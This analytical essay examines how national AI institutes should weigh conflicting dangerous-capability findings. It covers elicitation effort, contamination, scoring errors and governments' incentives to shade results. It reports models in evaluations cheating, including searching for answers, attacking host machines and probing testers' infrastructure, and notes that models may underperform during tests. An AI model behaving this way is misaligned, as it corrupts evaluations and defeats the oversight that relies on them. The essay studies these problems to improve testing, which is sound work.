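Leaving aside sampling error, institute A's 62% in the invented case means that $C$ is at least 62%, and institute B's 40% means that it is at least 40%. Both can be true of the same model. Since only A's result would put $C$ above the 50% threshold, an international body would just have to check that A's result is genuine, and B's result wouldn't count against it.

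That goes too far, because attackers' effort is limited too. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse risk from a model if they were better than any attacker at bringing out its abilities. They think current tests are well below that standard, and that once a model's weights are public, attackers are in much the same position as testers. How much B's failure proves therefore depends on how much more an attacker could get out of the model than B did.

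### How far scores move with effort

The gap can be large. In an early example that Barnett and Thiergart cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a security benchmark. With Project Naptime's new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of token budgets on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The study used up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks and ran every task ten times. The models could keep submitting new answers, and in half the runs they learned whether each answer was right.

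| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

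The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. A larger budget could add little to scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference, so a low score there is better evidence of a real limit, at least with that scaffold.

Hacking is at the other extreme. McFadyen and colleagues also looked at ten models' results on 71 hacking puzzles, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete 80% of hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, and with 50 million, 80% of those that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones.

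UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security firm Irregular, found that the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model might go from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If B's 40% came from a budget of 2.5 million tokens and rose at that rate, it would reach the 50% threshold at about 9 million. The average run in the study cost around $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, so B could run 100 such tasks five times each for about $5,000. A national institute would struggle to justify a negative finding that spending this much would have reversed.

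The number of attempts matters too. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer, average scores rose by amounts ranging from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the models were told whether they were right and 9.3 when they weren't. Someone breaking into a computer can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, so a hacking test that allows one answer and gives no feedback probably understates the danger.

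*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. One of the scaffolds also had different tools, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5's scores on the same tasks differed by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.

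Prompts may matter less than they once did. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), GPT-5 solved 94.0% of 1,317 problems without special instructions and 96.4% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. A more elaborate prompt no longer helped. But a model that already solves 94% has little room to improve, so the result may not apply to tasks that a model mostly fails.

Testers can also train the model further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before its release. They imitated an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing. On one set of biology questions, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. On hacking tasks, which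 the original had never refused, training barely changed the scores, and no other method added more than four points.

This seems to conflict with UK AISI's results on hacking, but the models that made the best use of large budgets were newer than gpt-oss, which came out in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues traced most of gpt-oss's failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management. A method may therefore help a later model a lot even if it didn't help an earlier one.

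A flawed test can also cause a low score. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of programming problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model may also perform below its ability during a test, so that even thorough testing produces a low score.

### How a positive finding can be wrong

A score is a lower bound only if the successes behind it are genuine, and they aren't if the model saw the answers in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents evidence that base models, which have had only the first stage of training, can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that aren't in their input. In a music task, the finished model Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges that a hidden test checked, although the instructions didn't mention them. Tasks can also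 contain their own answers. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), researchers checked models' successful fixes on a programming benchmark and found the solution in the problem's description or comments in about a third of cases.

Scoring programs can count cheating as success. CAISI searched its old test logs for cheating, and NIST reports that in at least 4.8% of the logs from one internal hacking benchmark, the model got credit for crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On two public benchmarks, the rates for each kind of cheating were 0.3% or lower.

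Attempts to cheat are more common than that among newer models. In UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), each model had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, under rules about what it could attack. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A second AI model read each run and flagged actions that broke the rules or went outside the task.

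All five models attempted to cheat. Over 475 runs per model, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The true rates may be higher, because the monitor could have missed some attempts. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked the machine they were running on. When UK AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

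These are rates of attempted cheating, and some attempts fail. UK AISI's staff also read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and they believe no undetected cheating has inflated the published scores. A less careful institute could get the wrong answer. Suppose the model in the invented case cheated in 14.1% of A's runs, and A counted all those runs as successes. The model's score without cheating could be as low as 47.9%, which is below the threshold. If it cheated in only 7.8% of runs, that score would be at least 54.2%, and A's finding would still hold.

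How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tried to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

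Some cheating is also evidence of danger. A model that finds the answer on the internet shows little hacking skill, but one that breaks into the testers' systems shows a lot. UK AISI once accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure. An institute should exclude such a run from the score and report it separately.

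Even a genuine success on a test may be weak evidence that a model could cause real harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that testers can't check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes such as exam questions. Two studies from February 2026 suggest how misleading a substitute can be. In one of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

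Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. All the novices attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus, and a randomly chosen half had AI models as well as the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those without. An institute that relied on the computer-based tasks would probably have overestimated how much the models of the time helped novices in a laboratory. But the novices with AI did get further through most of the individual steps, and those models are now well out of date.

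### What each institute should have to show

A should give B a demonstration that B can repeat, as the fixed rule would require, along with the transcripts, so that B can check them for cheating and scoring errors. The model should also succeed on new tasks, written after its training ended, in case it had memorised the originals. If it scored 62% again, A would need about 63 new tasks for the whole margin of error to stay above the 50% threshold. If the threshold instead describes an ability, A could need far fewer, since one clean break-in to a well-defended network shows that the model can do it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk assessments have to trace how harm would come about instead of measuring capability in isolation, and A should do this for its tasks.

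B, which found nothing, should document how hard it tried and state the smallest capability that its test would have detected. The laboratory trial is a good example. Hong and colleagues found no significant effect, but they also estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, and that their data probably ruled out anything above 2.6 times. A government that would worry about a doubling can see that the trial doesn't rule one out.

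For a hacking test, the smallest detectable capability depends partly on the number of attempts. If the model has the same chance of success each time and fails in all $n$ attempts, B can rule out, with 95% confidence, any success rate above

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If every attempt fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's success rate is 26% for 10 attempts and 3% for 100. After 10 failures, an institute can't rule out that the model breaks in one time in five, which would be enough for a criminal with many targets.

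B also has to show that more effort wouldn't have changed the result much. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply a score is still rising at the budget limit $b$:

$$g=\frac{s(b)-s(b/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

Here $g$ is the gain in points for a tenfold increase in budget, and a value below 1 counts as a sign that the score has levelled off. In the example where B's score rises by 5.4 points per doubling of the budget, $g$ is about 18, so B stopped far too early. UK AISI is working on a similar check, which it calls a "minimum informative budget".

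However, a score can level off because of a poor scaffold, as GPT-4 Turbo's might have done at 5%. To check for this, B can run its method on an older model that other teams have studied thoroughly. Suppose their best efforts got 60% from that model on B's tasks, and B gets 42%. B's method misses 18 points, so the disputed model, which scored 40%, could be capable of 58%. The gap might be even larger, because newer models tend to gain more from extra effort.

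Even if B passes both checks, its score should be far enough below the threshold to allow for better scaffolds later. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who claim a model lacks a dangerous ability must show a large margin of safety, because of what people may add to the model after release. An institute that makes the same claim should also have to show one. B's 40% is only 10 points below the threshold, and Starace found that one scaffold could add more than that. The margin should be wider for an open-weight model, since attackers can keep improving their scaffolds for years.

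In the invented case, A should prevail if its result holds up on new tasks and B's score is still rising at its budget limit. B's 40% would then show only what someone gets from the model with modest effort. If A's result doesn't hold up on the new tasks, its finding should be rejected, but that doesn't make the model safe. B would still have to meet its own burden of proof, and if it doesn't, an international body should report that neither institute has proved its claim. If both institutes meet their burdens, B should run A's scaffold, since B has probably missed whatever A found.

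The institutes should agree beforehand on the attacker that a negative finding has to cover, such as a team of five with $1 million and six months. Otherwise B could object that it is being asked for the impossible, because there is always another scaffold to try. B would then have to match that team's effort, which is demanding but finite, and possible only if the developer cooperates. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. It predicts that deeper access and more time would reduce both misses and false alarms. An institute that gets only a few days can still find a dangerous ability, but it should rarely claim that the model lacks one.

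### Counting the mistakes

How much weight a negative finding deserves depends on real error rates, which have to be measured. The invented rates behind the fixed rule made a positive finding the stronger evidence, but the real rates might not. Institutes could start by retesting open-weight models that they cleared a year or two ago. They could rerun the original tests with today's scaffolds and much larger budgets, and count how many models reach the old threshold. If none of 30 did, it would be unlikely that more than about 10% of such clearances were wrong. If ten did, a negative finding from a routine test would deserve little weight. The count would be a minimum, because the second test could also miss capabilities.

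They would need to do this separately for each kind of danger, since extra effort adds much more in hacking than in medicine. They should also check old positive findings against new tasks and, for biology, against laboratory trials. If positive findings often proved wrong and negative ones nearly always proved right, B's negative finding could deserve more weight than A's positive one.

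## Do governments have reasons to shade their findings?

Retesting old models would reveal honest mistakes, but it relies on both institutes wanting the right answer. National institutes belong to governments, and a finding can cost its country's companies billions. A government shades a finding when it pushes its institute towards a convenient answer, even if nobody lies outright. If that happens, swapping methods and sharing code won't end a dispute, because the government has a reason to raise a new technical point whenever the institutes settle one.

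### Who gains from which finding

Nobody appears to have measured how national interests affect institutes' findings, so this account of the incentives is based on reasoning rather than observed cases.

Suppose a model's developer is in institute B's country, the developer's main competitor is in institute A's country, and a treaty halts models that cross the threshold. B's government gains from a low finding, which keeps the model on sale. A's government gains from a high finding if it stops the model. A therefore has more reason to exaggerate when either institute's high finding is enough to halt the model, and B has more reason to understate when both institutes must report a high finding.

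Without a capability trigger, these incentives can reverse. A model that is very good at hacking is usually also good at programming, which customers pay for. B's government may then welcome a finding of high capability because it advertises the model, while A's government would rather call the model weak to protect its own companies' sales and the country's reputation as the leader.

| | If a high finding halts the model | If nothing follows from the finding |
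|---|---|---|
| Government of the developer's country | Prefers a low finding, to keep the model on sale | Prefers a high finding, for prestige and sales |
| Government of a competitor's country | Prefers a high finding, to stop the model | Prefers a low finding, to put off buyers |

Governments also have other interests. B's spies may want the model's hacking skills for themselves and prefer that nobody publishes anything about them. B's ministers may fear that a high finding will lead voters to demand regulation. Businesses in A's country may already depend on the model because it is cheap. A dangerous model would hurt people in B's country too, so B's government has a reason to want the truth, at least in private.

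### When shading pays

Let $G$ be what a government gains by shading, $d$ the chance that others detect it, and $P$ the penalty if they do. A government that weighs only these things will shade if

$$G>dP$$

If a government gains 100 units by shading its findings and faces a penalty of 150 units if caught, it benefits on average from shading unless the chance of detection exceeds $100/150$, or two thirds. The penalty could be a sanction under the treaty, or other governments' loss of trust in the institute's later findings.

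A government gains less from shading its findings when the model could do harm at home. Suppose an honest finding would stop the model's release, and the model, if released, has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of damage in B's own country. The expected damage is 50, which reduces the government's net gain to 50, and a chance of detection above one third is enough to deter it. Governments therefore have most reason to shade their findings when the danger falls mainly on other countries, or when their officials don't believe the danger is real.

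Investigators will also sometimes mistake an honest error for shading. If they do this with probability $f$, an honest government still expects to lose $fP$, and shading pays if

$$G>(d-f)P$$

With $f$ at 10%, the detection chance has to exceed about 77%. Doubling the penalty to 300 would lower that threshold to about 43%, but an honest government would then expect to lose 30 on each finding instead of 15, and it might prefer to stop reporting findings.

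The chance of being caught depends heavily on how a government shades its findings. Suppose others would catch a forged score 80% of the time, but a convenient choice of tests only 20% of the time. If the penalty is 150, the average penalty is 120 for forgery, which is more than forgery gains, and 30 for choosing convenient tests. So a penalty may deter governments from forging results but not from shading them in ways that are harder to detect.

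### Shading without lying

An institute that wants a low finding can run five sets of 100 tasks and report only the lowest score. A model with a true score of 55% will then fall below a 50% threshold about 51% of the time, instead of 13% with a single set. The result also depends on the kind of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked at least two months further behind on UK AISI's simulated network attack than on its narrow hacking tasks, so an institute could have defended either figure.

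An institute can also get lower findings by putting less effort into its tests, with a small token budget and a basic scaffold. A government can bring this about without ordering it, by keeping its institute short of money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. There is no sign that the US government keeps the budget small to get low findings. But an international body would struggle to tell whether an institute skipped a thorough test for lack of money or by choice.

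A government can also favor domestic models by choosing when to publish its findings, even if they are accurate. It can publish an alarming finding about a foreign model the week before the model launches, and hold back one about a domestic model until customers rely on it.

Silence is probably the safest method, since it leaves no statement for anyone to disprove. How much others can infer from it depends on how selective it is. Suppose 20% of models cross the threshold, and an institute publishes all its low findings and none of its high ones. Anyone who knows that it tested a model can then conclude from its silence that the model crossed. If the institute also withholds 30% of its low findings for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of staff, the probability that an unreported model crossed is

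$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.3}\approx45\%$$

If a government publishes nothing, the probability stays at its pre-test 20%. A government that wants to hide one bad result therefore does best to keep every result secret, and it can then truthfully claim to treat all models alike.

### British access to American models

A government that controls access to a model can also prevent conflicting findings. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, citing Politico, and reports that a British official confirmed the story. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. It announced that only a set of American organisations could use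 the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September.

The US government said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the request came while the White House was weighing the cybersecurity risks of more capable models. The government's reason is plausible, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software gives an advantage to whoever has it first.

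But it doesn't explain why the government would keep out an ally's testers, whose job is to find such flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The American official who explained the policy to Politico also said it applied "because they're American companies". That is a reason for the United States to go first, but it has little to do with security.

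In October the administration reportedly changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes this to the Telegraph, and neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the first news of the request and news of its reversal. The interruption was probably longer for Anthropic's models, since the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier in September.

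Three models came out around the time of the request. UK AISI could have tested the public versions as any customer could, presumably with their safeguards on, but too late to warn anyone before release. So the US government was able, at least for a while, to keep foreign institutes from contradicting its view of an unreleased American model. There is no public sign that it was trying to suppress a particular British finding, or that the British would have found anything the Americans missed.

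The government can do more than make requests. Stan, citing Bloomberg, adds that earlier in the year it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The government lifted export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models after Anthropic added safeguards, according to a video that accompanies *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's report that by July the government was also deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

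UK AISI can't legally compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. This gives the institute its own reason to shade its findings, because it may not get access to the next model if it embarrasses an American company or the White House. It has still published unwelcome results, including its warning about Mythos and its finding that five American models all attempted to cheat.

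### Restrictions on CAISI

In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July. Either the order took effect slowly or it didn't cover Chinese models. If it covered only American models, CAISI would be publishing findings about rivals' models but not about its own country's.

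ABC News reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research. NIST still issues guidance on how to test, so only the results seem to have stopped. A move to classified testing could explain this, but no official appears to have confirmed one. Disorganisation could also explain it. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since.

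CAISI has also moved closer to the president's staff. In October the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that someone could have findings "altered or muted" to please the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money, which would make its tests more thorough.

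The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*). The removal followed a Census Bureau report with ties to a think tank aligned with Trump, and nothing connects the change to AI. Still, CAISI's staff may now find it harder to object if an official asks them to change a conclusion.

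Outsiders can't check the government's testing plans either, because the White House has kept its voluntary testing framework secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents. The refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had reportedly asked the companies to withhold their models from Britain.

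There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. But with no published results or plan and a weaker rule against interference, others would have little chance of detecting an alteration, so $d$ in the model is low.

### How officials used the Kimi K3 result

The joint British and American assessment placed Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, and American officials used the model to make a political argument. The day after Moonshot AI released it, President Trump's adviser David Sacks said that Kimi K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned against regulation in the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*).

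About a week later, Sacks cited the assessment as proof that the panic over Kimi should stop. He argued that American models were still ahead and that Trump's light regulation was working. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also pointed to the assessment, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026).

So Sacks drew the same conclusion about regulation from the model's strength as from its weakness. An official who can use either answer has little reason to interfere with a test. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) describes the pressure on the administration because many companies preferred Chinese models to stronger but more expensive American ones. A low capability finding could help win those customers back, but it would also weaken the security case for banning Chinese models, which the administration was reportedly considering.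 UK AISI also put its name to the same result. The officials' statements show that a capability finding has political value, but they are weak evidence that anyone shaded this one.

The assessment is also evidence against the claim that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing. The US did not take part in the Network's 2025 exercise, but UK AISI and CAISI published their joint result about six weeks after the reported order to stop publishing. The American government gives up very little, though, by testing a rival's model with an ally. A joint test of an unreleased American model, with published results, would be better evidence of cooperation. The two countries' institutes published such tests in late 2024, under the previous administration.

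The Chinese government doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the assessment, or to have stated a general position on foreign tests of Chinese models. The nearest thing to either is a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, in which President Xi Jinping warned against stretching the idea of national security to put one country's interests above everyone else's. Chatham House takes this as a criticism of the United States. Xi spoke six days before the assessment came out, but a Chinese official could easily make the same complaint about an American finding that a Chinese model was dangerous.

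Chinese publicity for Kimi K3 fits the incentives of a country whose developers face no restrictions triggered by a model's capabilities. Moonshot AI claimed that the model was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. The state-owned newspaper China Daily ran the headline *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026). These claims don't necessarily conflict with the joint assessment, since the model did top coding leaderboards and the assessment covered only hacking. But if a treaty halted every model as capable as Claude Fable, Moonshot AI and the Chinese government would have a strong reason to argue that Kimi K3 was much less capable.

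### Safeguards

In the example with a gain of 100 and a penalty of 150, others have to detect shading more than two thirds of the time. No single safeguard is likely to catch that much, but several together can if they fail for different reasons. A check that catches 50% of shading and an independent one that catches 40% will together catch $1-0.5\times0.6=70\%$.

Under sealed simultaneous submission, each institute sends the international body a checksum of its full report by the same deadline and the report itself afterwards, so it can't change the report in between. This stops an institute from waiting for the other's score and then shading its own just enough to land on the other side of the threshold. The report should include a long random number, or someone could guess the contents of a short report and confirm the guess against the checksum.

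A checksum does not stop a government from choosing its answer in advance. But if a treaty required one for every model that an institute tested, a government would find it harder to stay silent about its tests. It could keep a report secret for security reasons, but it couldn't later deny that the report existed. To leave no trace, it would have to hide the whole test, which is difficult when the developer knows about it.

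Unlabelled control models of known ability, like the control samples used in chemical inspections, would expose an institute that makes too little effort or one that reports danger in a harmless model. An honest institute that misses 30% of dangerous models would miss all five of five dangerous controls only about 0.2% of the time. But it would miss at least three of the five about 16% of the time, so missing three wouldn't prove much.

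The safeguard fails if the institute can recognise the disputed model, because it can then test the controls thoroughly and put less effort into the disputed one. An institute probably knows its own country's leading models well, and many models will name their maker if asked. The international body would have to serve all the models through the same plain interface and choose controls that resemble the disputed model. Even then, an experienced tester might recognise a model by its style.

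Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI is well placed to act as an "honest broker" because neither AI superpower created it. An institute from a third state can detect when another institute has chosen convenient tests or made too little effort, because it chooses and runs its own tests. UK AISI could do this well in a dispute between China and the United States over an open-weight model, which it could test without anyone's permission.

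To test a closed American model, Britain's institute would need the cooperation of the developer and perhaps of the White House, and the events of September show how quickly it could lose that cooperation. Britain is also likely to be a party to a dispute. Institutes in Japan or Singapore could take its place, but they would need access too. A treaty could require developers to admit a tester from a third country on the same day as their own country's institute, so that a government couldn't gain by testing first.

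If an institute publishes its logs, anyone can check whether the token budget ran out or a scoring program rejected correct answers. A summary like the Kimi K3 assessment, which didn't name the American models, isn't enough. Where logs contain dangerous material, reviewers with security clearance from several countries could read them instead. But readers still can't tell from the logs whether the institute ran other tests and left them out, unless it registered its plan beforehand.

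| | Choice of tests | Lack of effort | Timing | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed submission | No | No | Yes | Only if every test needs a checksum |
| Hidden controls | Partly | Yes, unless the institute recognises the disputed model | No | No |
| Third-state testers | Yes | Yes | Only with early access | Only with access |
| Published logs | Only with a registered plan | Yes | Partly, from the dates | No |

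Registering the plan for a test and sealing its result would probably be the easiest combination to start with, because neither requires a government to share a model or reveal a secret. Testing by a third country would catch more shading, but a government with something to hide would resist that measure the most.

### How shading would show up

A single suspicious finding rarely proves shading, because an honest institute can make the same mistake. A pattern across many models is more informative. Suppose A and B have each tested ten models from each country, under a treaty with a capability trigger, and their average scores are:

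| | A's score | B's score | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from A's country | 45% | 55% | −10 |
| Models from B's country | 60% | 50% | +10 |

If A simply had a weaker method, it would get lower scores than B for both groups of models, by about the same amount. Subtracting one gap from the other removes that kind of difference:

$$(45-55)-(60-50)=-20$$

If the gap between A and B normally varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 8 points, the 20-point figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. A might know its own country's models better, but that should raise their scores, not lower them. Without a trigger, the test is harder to interpret, because familiarity and boasting would both raise the scores.

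The figure doesn't show which institute is shading its findings. Either one may be understating its own country's models and exaggerating the other's. A third institute's scores could help show which. If they averaged 55% for the models from A's country and 50% for those from B's, they would match B's scores, which would suggest that A is shading.

Nobody can run this test on the British and American institutes yet, because all the models on which both published results in 2026 were Chinese. If CAISI published its results for American models that UK AISI had also tested, outsiders could begin to compare the two institutes' results, but they would still need results for British models to complete the calculation.

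Comparing what an institute's technical staff concluded with what the government released would provide more direct evidence. Staff could deposit a sealed copy of each draft with a court, an auditor or the international body before any political official reads it. If someone later alleged interference, investigators could open the draft and compare it with the published report. A match would show that the government had not altered the report, but officials could still have pressed staff to choose an easier test before they wrote it.
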